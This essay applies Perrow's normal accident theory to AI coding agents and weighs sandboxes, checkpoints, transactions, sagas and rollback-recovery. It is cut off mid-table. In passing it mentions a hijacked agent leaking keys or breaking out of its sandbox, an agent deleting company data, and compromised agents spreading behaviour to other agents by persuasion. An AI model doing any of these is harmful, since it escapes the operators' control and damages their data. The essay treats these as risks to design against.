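# Does the ability to undo make software agent systems loosely coupled? Sandboxes, rollback and irreversible actions

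## Perrow's theory of accidents and the parts of an agent pipeline

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technologies have serious accidents even when nobody involved has done anything badly wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984; 1999 edition). He claimed that if a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and its processes leave no time or room to recover, it will eventually have an accident that no safeguard could have ruled out.

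AI agents that work through software are hard to fit into the theory. An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by calling programs to search files, edit them and run commands, and uses the results to choose its next step. Such systems can be very hard to understand. But unlike the reactor core at Three Mile Island, much of what they work with is data that people can copy beforehand and restore afterwards.

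### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's first dimension is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or hard-to-understand ways. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he contrasted an assembly line with a chemical plant. A failure in the middle of the line will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. The chemical plant uses waste heat from one part of the process to warm another, which saves fuel but lets one fault disturb both parts at once. Perrow called plain, expected interactions linear, and he thought they predominate in all systems, including reactors. Accident-prone systems may have only slightly fewer of them than other systems do. Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of Perrow's book, puts the share at perhaps 90 percent instead of 99.

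Coupling is the second dimension. A tightly coupled process has little time, slack or choice of method between one step and the next. In a loosely coupled one, delays, substitutions and improvised repairs can absorb a failure. Perrow expected systems with both high complexity and tight coupling to have normal accidents, also known as system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and the trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Such accidents are rare, and "normal" refers to the character of the system rather than to their frequency.

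The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, when the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it and then stuck open. The control room instruments showed the valve as closed because, as Perrow explained in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the indicator registered only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not the valve's actual position. No instrument measured the water over the core, so the operators relied on the level in a different vessel. That level was high, and they cut back the emergency cooling water for fear of overfilling that vessel. The core overheated and partly melted, although the small release of radioactivity had no detectable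 effect on anyone's health. Perrow counted four failures, three of which had happened before, and judged that the crew could easily have handled any one of them alone. The crew also had little time, because steam generators of this make could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes for other firms' designs.

Most accidents are not system accidents. Perrow distinguished system accidents from component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence. American nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. According to the Ohio University review, Perrow estimated that about a tenth of these were accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. He also did not regard Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger shuttle or the Exxon Valdez as true system accidents,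 because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong folder because someone gave it permission to delete anything, that is a component failure accident, even if the loss is severe.

### Where Perrow placed different industries

Perrow plotted industries and institutions on a chart with the two dimensions as its axes. Four of them sit near the corners.

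| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| Loose coupling | Post office | Universities |

A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed part before it makes others fail, but its failures are easy to understand. A university is loosely coupled, but its departments, committees and students affect each other in many unplanned ways. These interactions do little harm because the university can find a substitute for an absent teacher or dean, students can take many courses in a different order, and administrators can delay or retract a mistaken decision. Perrow's description of loose coupling therefore included the ability to undo things.

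Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgment rather than measurement. Their positions are matters of degree and can change. He wrote that air traffic control used to be more tightly coupled, until separation rules and narrow air lanes became technically feasible. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, describe the result in more detail. Controllers work in sectors that hardly interact, hand aircraft over by a limited and careful procedure, and keep enough distance between planes that someone can correct a mistake before it matters. The three engineers think Perrow was too pessimistic. In their reading, he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity, and overlooked others such as decoupling, which often reduces it.

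They also point out that tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, so the two axes are not fully independent. In 1981, Perrow himself used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as near-synonyms. Anyone who loosens a system's coupling should therefore also check whether its complexity has changed.

### The marks of tight coupling

Perrow gave four main signs of a tightly coupled system. The examples come partly from him and partly from the Ohio University review.

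1. Its processes depend on time. A chemical reaction runs at its own pace and cannot stand by until someone attends to it.
2. Its steps come in a fixed sequence. Advanced courses in a university subject require the introductory ones first, while students can take general requirements in almost any order.
3. Only one method reaches the goal. A carmaker can switch materials or contract out a subsystem, whereas the operators of a hydroelectric dam have far fewer alternatives.
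4. There is little slack. A loosely coupled operation can waste some supplies or labor, run badly for a while and throw out the substandard product. A tightly coupled one has to go right or it stops.

Perrow wrote that tightly coupled systems can survive failures, but mostly those that someone prepared for in advance, with devices such as emergency coolant pumps. Loosely coupled systems can have such devices too, and their operators also have a fair chance of finding a substitute on the spot. Operators of tightly coupled systems can sometimes improvise too. At Three Mile Island, the crew kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One failed rather quickly, and the other ran for days until natural circulation took over. Perrow's point was that tight coupling leaves few such opportunities. He also warned that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to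 count on improvisation as a safety margin and neglect to install even quite obvious protections.

### What counts as high risk

Perrow's policy conclusions covered fewer systems than his theory did. They concerned high-risk systems, which he defined as those that could kill hundreds of people at once, or disable or shorten the lives of thousands, perhaps millions. Three Mile Island qualified because of the harm it could have caused, although the accident had no detectable victims. He argued that some high-risk systems, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons, are so dangerous that society should abandon them.

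A company may not survive losing its customer database, but the loss is not a catastrophe in Perrow's sense unless lives depend directly on the database, as they might in a hospital. The structural part of the theory still applies to software. Perrow extended it to banking and financial systems, and in 2001 he named software failures among the possible new entrants to the list of risky systems. In the same article he took comfort from the year 2000 date change, which could have made many computers fail at once. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

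### The programmer's meaning of coupling

Programmers used "coupling" in a different sense before Perrow wrote, and the overlap causes confusion. In *Structured design*, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974) defined it as the strength of association that a connection creates between one module of a program and another. They were interested in how easily a programmer can understand and change the source code. If modules depend heavily on each other, changing one causes errors in a second, and fixing those causes errors in a third. They called these "ripple" effects.

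One way to measure the danger of shared data is to count the paths along which a change or an error can travel between modules. When *M* modules share *N* pieces of data, there are *N* × *M* × (*M* − 1) such paths, because each module can affect every other one through each piece. Three modules that share 25 variables have 150 paths.

That formula does not include time. Two modules can be badly entangled in the programmer's sense and cause no trouble while their program sits idle for a month, until someone edits it. Conversely, two programs with a clean, simple interface are tightly coupled in Perrow's sense if one must respond to the other within a tenth of a second and has no substitute.

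Writers on software often merge the two senses of coupling. The Recurse Center, a programmers' retreat, published an excerpt from the book *Kill It with Fire* that introduces Perrow's theory and then explains tight coupling through two code bases that must change together. The excerpt later returns to Perrow's concern, describing tight coupling as leaving less time for intervention. It also notes that programmers usually loosen the connection between two components by adding another layer of software, which makes the whole more complex. Whether undo loosens an agent pipeline is a question about Perrow's coupling, which concerns time, slack and alternatives while the system is running.

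### An agent pipeline, step by step

An agent pipeline is a chain of steps in which one or more AI models call software tools and each step uses the results of earlier ones. For example, suppose a programmer at an online shop asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to fix failing tests, which are small programs that check whether the shop's code behaves as it should. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps that may follow. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. A larger task can chain dozens of actions. The agent can also connect to outside services and start subagents, which work separately and report back with a summary.

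An agent pipeline leaves plenty of room for interactive complexity. If the agent misreads the first error message, it may search for the wrong files and then make sound edits to them. In a long session, the conversation can outgrow what the model can take in at once. Claude Code then compresses it into a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from early on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one agent system in everyday operation, traces the incidents to the connections between components, although 4,286 tests covered the components themselves. Perrow would have predicted this pattern, but one system run by one person and an AI assistant cannot show how common it is.

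Several ordinary tools of software work let people contain or reverse what an agent does, and they work on different things.

Version control records successive versions of a project's files. Git, a widely used version control system, models that history as a series of snapshots of a whole folder, according to MIT's *Version Control (Git)*. The shop's programmers can therefore compare the agent's edits with an earlier snapshot or return to it. Claude Code also saves its own checkpoints, separate from Git. It copies each file before editing it, and the user can rewind by pressing Escape twice.

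A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the one for Claude Code, which uses the operating system to enforce limits on files and network connections so that the agent can work with fewer permission requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says both limits are necessary because a hijacked agent could send out secret keys if the network were open, or break out of the sandbox and reach the network if file access were unrestricted.

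A staging environment is a copy of a live system where people test changes before they reach real users or data. The shop's repaired code would run there first, on invented or copied orders. If the code fails, the programmers lose only an afternoon's work, provided the copy is separate from the live system.

A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If the repair moves 10,000 orders to a new table in one transaction and fails at order 6,000, the database discards the partial work and leaves the orders as they were. Once a transaction has committed, meaning that its changes have taken effect, the database can no longer discard them this way, and undoing them requires a backup or a further change.

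Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. For the shop, that could mean undoing the agent's edits, restoring last night's copy of the database, or restoring the previous version of the website. Each is a separate operation that leaves the other parts of the system as they were.

Claude Code's checkpoints cover file changes but not actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user controls those actions through permissions instead. If a test accidentally sends receipts to real customers, rewinding the code does not recall the emails. Such an email is an external effect, a change outside the state that the agent's operator can restore.

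Perrow's criteria do not settle whether an agent pipeline with the ability to undo is loosely or tightly coupled. He gave the chance to retract a mistaken decision as one reason a university is loosely coupled. But people have to set up checkpoints and backups beforehand, and he considered reliance on recovery aids planned in advance typical of tight coupling. Does the ability to undo give a pipeline enough time, slack and choice to absorb failures that nobody foresaw? How much of that remains once its actions reach data, people and systems that its operator cannot restore?

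## The conceptual argument over whether undo loosens coupling

Besides time, sequence, method and slack, Perrow's full checklist for coupling has two more criteria, buffers and substitutes. In *Accidents, Normal*, he explained that engineers plan all of a system's buffers and substitutes when it is tightly coupled, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can also find some that happen to be available.

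The online shop's coding agent can serve as a test case. The scores in the table are judgments, as Perrow's were, and they cover only files and data that the shop can copy.

| Criterion | With a sandbox and rollback | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Can the work wait? | Loose. The agent can stop between two steps and resume next week. | Loose between steps, but a half-finished change to live data cannot wait. |
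| Can the order change? | Mostly loose. The agent can try a risky change first, on a copy. | Tighter. Every check has to come before the risky change. |
| Is there more than one method? | Loose. Many different edits can fix a failing test. | Loose, for the same reason. |
| Is there slack? | Loose. A failed attempt costs only time and computing. | Tight. A failed attempt stays in the live files or data. |
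| Where do buffers come from? | Mostly from planning: checkpoints, backups, a staging environment. | Mostly from luck, such as a colleague's copy of the files. |
| Where do substitutes come from? | The agent can write its own tools, within the sandbox's limits. | The agent can write its own tools and use anything it can reach. |

Undo makes the biggest difference to slack. Each failed repair would otherwise leave something behind that the next attempt has to work around. With undo, the agent can try a repair five times and the shop can throw four of the attempts away. Undo also makes the order of the work somewhat more flexible. It has little to do with choosing another method, finding a substitute or waiting, since an agent can pause for a week without any snapshots.

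A sandbox can tighten a pipeline's coupling in one respect, because it blocks substitutes as well as dangerous actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. If the server that usually supplies a piece of software is down, the agent cannot switch to another server that the sandbox blocks.

The row on buffers shows why simply adding up the scores would be misleading. Perrow listed fortuitous buffers, such as last month's orders turning up on an old laptop in a shop without backups, under loose coupling, and deliberate ones, such as nightly backups, under tight coupling. Yet the shop with nightly backups is plainly better off.

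### Whether people can keep up

Even if an agent can pause, someone has to notice a reason to pause it. According to the Ohio University review of Perrow's book, a system is not tightly coupled if everything in it happens slowly compared with human thinking. But an agent can run several commands in the time its user needs to read one.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists four factors that determine whether an operator can step in before an AI system's error becomes an accident: the delay before the output has an effect, the visibility of the system's state, the attention people pay to it, and their ability to correct a problem once they find it. The paper warns that when the delay is short, as in automated stock trading, a system can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before anyone notices. The shop's agent does well on correction, since the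 programmers can switch it off and restore the files, but badly on delay and probably on attention.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, reports that nothing stopped the system in four of five documented cases of harm. Five cases are too few to show how often this happens, but restoring files helps little while the agent that damaged them is still running.

Before agents of this kind were common, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They considered AI systems highly complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected coupling to tighten and already saw exceptions, such as conversational systems that produced replies through a chain of separate models. They defined tight coupling by how far an error in one part can spread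 to others, and wrote little about time or slack.

Their reason no longer holds. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats fixed pipelines that chain language-model tasks with tools and scripts as a standard type of system. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee describe agents that call each other as tools and share a workspace in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. AI has therefore moved toward tight coupling as Bianchi and colleagues defined it. Whether it has done so under Perrow's definition depends on whether the links between the models leave any room for delay and correction.

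To leave such room, Bianchi and colleagues proposed that if a language model controlled a self-driving car's brakes and steering, the user could confirm each operation on a screen. Coding agents have since put this idea into wide use. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But the website Hyrax reported on a test in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They blocked roughly 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and its rate stayed flat.

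Users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, and Hyrax infers from this that they read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. A confirmation screen for each command therefore adds delay but not much checking. A classifier can check commands at the agent's own speed, but it missed 116 of the dangerous commands in the test, and the shop would have to rely on being able to undo those.

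### The case for loose coupling by design

Perrow's chart places the university among systems that are complex but loosely coupled. The argument for placing such a pipeline near it starts from what happens after a mistake gets past every check.

Once an agent and any programs it started have stopped, the copied files in its sandbox stay as they are. Programmers can therefore take an afternoon or a month to find out what went wrong, however quickly the agent made the mistake. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, keeps producing heat after it shuts down. The Ohio University review explains that operators have to carry away large amounts of this heat for days because the fission products continue to decay.

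Isolation also limits what the mistake affects. If the agent corrupts 10,000 copied orders, the real orders are unchanged. The shop can start again from the same point with a different model, a different sequence of steps or a human programmer.

Perrow came to favor modular systems. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) contrasted tightly integrated systems, which serve speed and efficiency, with networks of modules whose designers expect some parts to fail and keep the failures from spreading. He thought modules make complexity less interactive and coupling less tight, and let people test each part separately. A sandboxed agent comes close to being such a module.

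The case that undo loosens coupling is most convincing for work that ends in a proposal, such as a set of edits that a programmer may accept or discard. It weakens if people use the added safety to produce more. *Can software learn from nuclear power?*, a software engineer's essay on Perrow's book, asks whether software's advantages make systems less error-prone or only let engineers add more complexity at the same reliability. The essay compares this to truck drivers who drive downhill faster once they have better brakes. Anthropic presents auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for longer, and reports that business customers who use it deliver about 25 percent more code changes. If the shop runs ten agents unattended instead of one because it has backups, it has used up some of the slack that the backups gave it.

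### Recovery that somebody planned

Three Mile Island had emergency pumps but was still tightly coupled. A pipeline with checkpoints and backups may likewise be a tightly coupled system with good safety equipment.

But a pump and a snapshot differ in how much their designers have to foresee. An emergency coolant pump deals only with a loss of cooling. A snapshot restores the shop's files whether an agent misread an error message, a programmer typed the wrong command or two harmless scripts combined badly. Dulac and colleagues similarly point out that shipbuilders can provide lifeboats without predicting every possible cause of a sinking. A snapshot still depends on some predictions, because somebody has to have copied the right data recently enough and kept the copy where the same failure cannot reach it.

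Agents may also be able to recover in ways nobody planned. At the end of *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow called for more study of resilience that comes from multiple paths that engineers never intended but operators, or even customers, discover. An agent that can read an error message, write a new script and try another route seems well suited to finding such paths. For example, if the shop cannot load its backup because the database's format has changed since the last copy, the agent might write a converter.

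That argument rests on what agents can do, not on documented rescues. Improvised repairs can also go badly wrong, as one did when an agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS. Improvisation needs broad access, which a sandbox is designed to prevent, so on live data, more freedom to improvise means less containment. The shop can have both freedom and containment only on a copy, where the agent may try anything because the programmers can discard the result.

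People may also become worse at improvising when agents do the routine work. Brown and Patterson, in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, observed that automated systems can almost always reach exceptional states that need a person. These tend to be the most obscure problems, and people are especially likely to make mistakes on them if automation has removed their everyday contact with the system. A snapshot lets them undo a bad repair, which is a good reason to have one even if it does not settle where the pipeline belongs on the chart.

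### Complexity that remains

Rollback restores data but leaves in place the connections that caused the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* follows an agent system in which none of the failing parts was complex. One incident arose from the combination of a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), a function that did not follow such links, and one particular way of starting the program. Each was correct by itself, and restoring yesterday's files would have brought back all three. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of parts, and tests cover only the combinations that someone thought of.

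Such failures do not require an attacker. *EAIR* (2026) examines risks that arise when several agents work together in a company, and its test scenarios do not require hostile instructions hidden in what the agents read. It lists the idea of normal accidents among the precursors to its categories.

Complexity alone, however, does not make a system prone to normal accidents, and Perrow wrote that universities even value their unexpected interactions. The objection therefore matters mainly when complexity interferes with undo. It can do this by hiding a fault, because someone has to know that something is wrong, and when it began, to roll it back. If the shop's agent introduces a subtle pricing error and nobody notices for ten days, the programmers can still restore the old database, but most of the slack is gone because they would have to either lose ten days of orders or separate the good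 changes from the bad ones by hand.

Sandboxes reduce complexity more than rollback does because they remove connections beforehand. If isolation cut the shared variables in the earlier three-module example from 25 to five, an error would have 30 possible paths instead of 150.

Isolation is harder when agents can write to each other. Nagaraj and Lee model a large group of agents in which a compromised one can spread harmful behavior through technical links, such as shared credentials, or through messages that persuade other agents to act. Suppose each compromised agent passes the behavior to an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through messages. The behavior would die out if it spread by only one route, because each average is below one. With both routes the average is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31 percent of the agents. These numbers are illustrative, and adding them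 assumes that an agent compromised by one route can spread the behavior by both. But if that assumption is even roughly right, a company that has checked only the technical links may greatly overestimate how isolated its agents are.

### Safety devices as a source of accidents

Undo also adds machinery to a system. Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, argued that add-on safety measures cause a disproportionate share of accidents, and that engineers should design such measures in from the start. The only one of the four failures at Three Mile Island without a precedent was in a newly installed safety device. Dulac and colleagues cite the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

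In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2017) suggested that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will be caused by either an attempt to fix a minor incident or unexpected behavior in a subsystem meant to improve reliability. His three examples are outages in Amazon's cloud services. The 2012 outage involved a memory leak in a program that monitored the health of servers. In the 2015 outage, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service by following a procedure that was presumably there to tolerate faults. The 2017 outage involved a manual intervention by staff investigating a slow billing system. According to the software news site InfoQ, Hochstein later explained that making a system more reliable often makes it more complex.

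In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, the safety researcher David Woods (2025) presents findings from a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automatic protections against failure sometimes failed themselves and misled the crew. Complex automation could also hide connections that turned supposedly separate backups into a single point of failure. A shop has the same problem if one password opens both its database and its backups.

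These examples show that protective machinery can cause accidents, and retry and restore functions have produced new faults in experiments with agents. But the examples cannot establish that such machinery causes more accidents than it prevents, because Hochstein and the aviation researchers examined things that went wrong, not the failures the machinery averted. Safety equipment will also figure in a larger share of the incidents in a very reliable system, because most of the ordinary causes of trouble have been removed.

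In the same 1999 article, Perrow recommended dividing complex systems into units joined by monitored links, even if this made them somewhat less efficient. A sandbox resembles such a unit if the agent's files and network requests can leave it only at a few controlled points. A staged release also resembles this design, because a company gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for trouble before giving it to everyone. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, staging reduces the shared risk to a group of coding agents because a bad update reaches fewer of them at once.

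Whether an undo tool is an add-on depends on whether it was built into the system or attached later. Transactions are part of how a database works, and programmers used version control long before they used agents, so an agent that edits files under Git works in a system that already allowed reversal. A cleanup script attached to a live pipeline after its first accident is much closer to what Perrow warned about. A fully separate copy adds fewer new connections than most safety devices, and *The Law of Stop* points out that it can survive a failure of both the AI system and its stopping mechanisms.

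### Doubts about Perrow's categories

Dulac and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that finding the right place on Perrow's chart can settle the matter. Other scholars had cited aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled systems that nevertheless had few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that carriers are not tightly coupled, at least in peacetime, when crews can delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather. In wartime, crews have less freedom to wait.

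Coupling can therefore change with the situation even when the design, including the rollback tools, stays the same. On a quiet afternoon, the shop's programmers can spend three hours restoring a database and checking the result. If the checkout breaks on the busiest shopping day of the year, the shop loses orders every minute that work takes, and somebody will want to skip the checks.

They also object that Perrow assumed accidents begin with failed components. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its landing legs and its software both worked correctly. The legs produced stray signals as they unfolded. Its engineers understood such signals to mean touchdown, so the software shut down the engines too early. Agents can do harm in the same way, when every command succeeds and every test passes but the result is not what the shop wanted. A rollback triggered only by an error message would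 then never start. If the fault lies in the instructions, restoring the files and running the agent again will repeat it.

Dulac and colleagues treat safety as a property of a whole system, which inspecting a single valve cannot establish. By the same reasoning, a sandbox alone does not make a pipeline loosely coupled. Coupling also depends on what the agent can reach from inside the sandbox, who is waiting for the result and whether anyone is watching.

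They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly approaches to safety, and would rather remove the hazard. For the shop, this would mean denying the agent permission to delete live orders instead of relying on a backup. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about coding agents. In their model, the remaining risk from irreversible operations can be lowered only by removing the ability to perform them or limiting which agents have it, not by rollback or review after the fact. Much of this result follows from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, and the model leaves open which of an agent's actions are irreversible.

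## What recovery theory says can be undone

Database researchers were sorting actions by whether a program can undo them decades before anyone built an AI agent. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) distinguished three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a scratch file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone by the database if the larger task they belong to fails. Nobody can undo real actions, and Gray's examples of these included operating a cash dispenser. In an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, he added drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile.

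Suppose the online shop's agent has to correct an invoice, charge the customer's card and email a receipt. Two customers are named Silva, and the agent picks the wrong one. It changes that customer's invoice from $900 to $1,200, charges their card $1,200 and emails them the receipt. Every step succeeds, so no error appears. The invoice is in the shop's own database, but the charge has gone to a card company and the receipt to the customer's inbox.

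### Atomic transactions and waiting

In the most common design Gray described, a database keeps transactions atomic, or all-or-nothing, by logging the old and new values of each record it changes. To undo a transaction, it works backward through the log and restores the old values. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth. Theseus could follow the string back to the entrance, but doing so did not revive the Minotaur. Similarly, restoring the old values does not reverse a transaction's effects outside the database.

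Gray proposed postponing real actions. The database records that it must charge the card and send the email, but does neither until the transaction commits. If someone notices before then that this is the wrong Silva, the invoice goes back to 900 dollars and the customer receives no charge or email. Gray classed the commit itself as a real action, so afterwards the shop can only take a compensating action, a new action meant to offset one that cannot be erased. For example, an employer who has underpaid someone makes a second payment for the difference.

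Postponing an action until after the commit works better for a cash dispenser than for a card payment. If a shop commits a new invoice before charging the card, the card company may still decline the charge, and the shop cannot find out whether it will without making the request.

A transaction also has to hide its unfinished changes. Suppose the agent's transaction changes an invoice from 900 to 1,200 dollars, and a program adding up the day's invoices reads the new figure before the transaction commits. If the transaction then aborts, the shop has to undo the program's report as well, but the report may already have committed. To prevent this, the database can lock the invoice, which makes the reporting program wait until the agent's transaction ends. The program then reads 1,200 dollars if the transaction committed, or 900 if it aborted.

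Such waits did little harm in the systems Gray knew. The largest airlines and banks had about 100 transactions active at any moment, each lasting a second or two, and roughly one in 1,000 had to wait. An agent may take a minute to choose its next step, or wait overnight for a manager's approval, and the invoice would stay locked all that time.

Two transactions can also block each other. If one agent has locked the invoice and needs the customer's address, while another has locked the address and needs the invoice, neither can continue until the database aborts one of the transactions. Gray reported that these deadlocks appeared to increase with the square of the number of simultaneous transactions and the fourth power of their size. By that estimate, transactions that touch ten times as many records would deadlock 10,000 times as often.

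Some designs reduce waiting by keeping old versions of every record, so the reporting program can read 900 dollars while the agent is still working. But Gray pointed out that when changes conflict, the database aborts a writer instead of making it wait. Being aborted could be worse than waiting for an agent that has been working for an hour.

When a transaction spans several databases, a coordinator first asks each one whether it is ready to commit. A database that has agreed can no longer back out by itself and has to wait for the coordinator's decision. A card company has little reason to give an online shop that much control over its records.

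### Sagas and unfinished work

Gray recognized that atomic transactions would not suit long tasks involving several organizations. His example was a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms. Each booking is a finished transaction for the company that accepts it, so if the customer calls off the trip, the agent must cancel each booking separately. Gray proposed that the system log a compensating action for every completed step.

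In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem developed the "saga", a long task split into steps that each take effect immediately and each have a compensating action. According to Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga*, the aim was to shorten how long databases hold locks, which keep other transactions from working on the same data.

When the invoice task runs as a saga, the agent changes the invoice and commits, then charges the card, then sends the email. If the shop later cancels the task, it sends a correction, refunds the 1,200 dollars and changes the invoice back to 900. No other program has to wait for the whole task to finish. However, the reporting program may have read the invoice before the shop changed it back. Its total is then 300 dollars too high, and changing the invoice back does not correct the report.

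Compensation gets harder if another program has changed the same record. Suppose a delivery program adds a 50-dollar fee to the mistaken invoice, raising it to 1,250 dollars. If the shop restores the old value of 900, it erases the fee, but if it subtracts the 300 dollars that the agent added, it gets the correct total of 950. Gray therefore suggested logging the difference instead of the old and new values, because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. He added that nobody knew how far this trick could be generalized. Logging differences doesn't help if two programs have overwritten a delivery address one after the other.

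Somebody also has to write a compensating action for every step, and that action can fail. A refund, for example, might not go through because the customer has closed the account. Gray suggested sending a message to ask a human for help as a last resort.

In Perrow's terms, a lock tightens coupling because other programs cannot continue until the transaction ends. A saga loosens coupling but allows more interactive complexity, since any program can act on a change that the shop later reverses. To find those programs, the shop would need a record of which programs read which data. Gray described an early proposal for such a record, in which a correction would pass automatically to every transaction that had relied on the bad data. Another researcher showed that the amount of dependency information grows exponentially.

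### How one rollback forces others

Even if nothing they do has effects outside the system, agents that exchange messages cannot always roll back separately. Randell named this problem the domino effect in 1975. Under the definition in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025), a single error can make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover if they have not coordinated their recovery.

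*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) explains that if a sender rolls back to before it sent a message, the receiver has to roll back to before the message arrived. Otherwise the system would contain a message that nobody had sent.

Suppose the shop's order agent, invoice agent and report agent each save a checkpoint when they start at 9:00. The order agent saves another at 9:20, the invoice agent at 9:30 and the report agent at 9:40. The invoice agent messages the order agent at 9:05 and 9:35, the report agent messages the invoice agent at 9:10 and 9:45, and the order agent messages the report agent at 9:25. At 10:00 the report agent crashes.

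1. The report agent returns to 9:40, before it sent its 9:45 message. The invoice agent received that message, so it has to return to 9:30.
2. This cancels the invoice agent's 9:35 message, and the order agent has to return to 9:20.
3. This cancels the order agent's 9:25 message. The report agent's 9:40 checkpoint was saved after that message arrived, so the report agent has to go all the way back to 9:00.
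4. This cancels its 9:10 message, which is part of the invoice agent's 9:30 checkpoint. The invoice agent returns to 9:00.
5. This cancels the invoice agent's 9:05 message, so the order agent returns to 9:00 too.

All three agents lose an hour's work because of one crash, although each had a checkpoint no more than 40 minutes old. If they had all saved their state together at 9:30, they would have lost only half an hour. Coordinating checkpoints takes extra work, and in its simplest form the agents have to stop exchanging messages while they save. Randell's remedy, "conversations", also coordinated the recovery of interacting processes.

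Another remedy is to log the messages. The report agent can then restart from 9:40 and process the same messages in the same order. If it behaves exactly as before, it sends the same message at 9:45 and the others do not have to roll back. This requires logging everything unpredictable that affected the agent, including the language model's replies, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

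Elnozahy and colleagues limit their survey to failures in which a process stops, leaving out those in which it keeps running and does the wrong thing, as the shop's agent did with the two Silvas. Repeating the 9:45 message exactly is right after a crash, but if the message was wrong, an exact replay sends the same wrong message again. In that case the shop wants the invoice agent to roll back, even though the logging was meant to make that unnecessary.

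### What has already left the system

No method of rollback can undo what a system has already sent to the outside world. This is called the output commit problem. Elnozahy and colleagues give two examples: a printer cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has paid out. Similarly, if the order agent had charged a card at 9:15, rolling the system back to 9:00 would leave a real charge that no agent had any record of.

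The standard solution is to ensure that the system never has to roll back past an output. Before sending anything, the system saves enough information to recover its state at the moment of sending. The shop would therefore save the agent's decision to charge the card, and everything that led to it, before contacting the card company. Otherwise the agent might crash just after the charge, restart from an older checkpoint and charge the card again, for a total of 2,400 dollars. The shop also has to save the card company's reply, since the company may not send it twice.

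A gap remains if the agent crashes after sending the request but before receiving the reply, because it restarts with no record of whether the charge went through. In Gray's design, each postponed action carried a sequence number so the system could discard repeats. An idempotency key does the same job between companies. It is an identifier that lets a server detect a repeated request and carry it out only once.

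All this saving takes time. In 1985 Strom and Yemini published a method that confines most of the waiting to outputs. They also described it in a patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*. Each part of the system can act on an incoming message before saving it. Every message carries a list with one number for each part of the system, identifying the latest message at that part on which it depends.

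Suppose the invoice agent's list is (4, 7, 2), with one number each for the order, invoice and report agents. A message arrives with the list (6, 3, 5). The invoice agent takes the larger number for each of the other two agents and adds one to its own, which gives (6, 8, 5). It can start preparing the charge immediately, but the system holds back the request to the card company until it has saved the order agent's messages up to number 6, the invoice agent's up to 8 and the report agent's up to 5.

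Elnozahy and colleagues compare these recovery methods by how far a failure can push a process back and how quickly the process can release output. Four of the methods show the range.

| Method | Furthest rollback | Speed of output |
|---|---|---|
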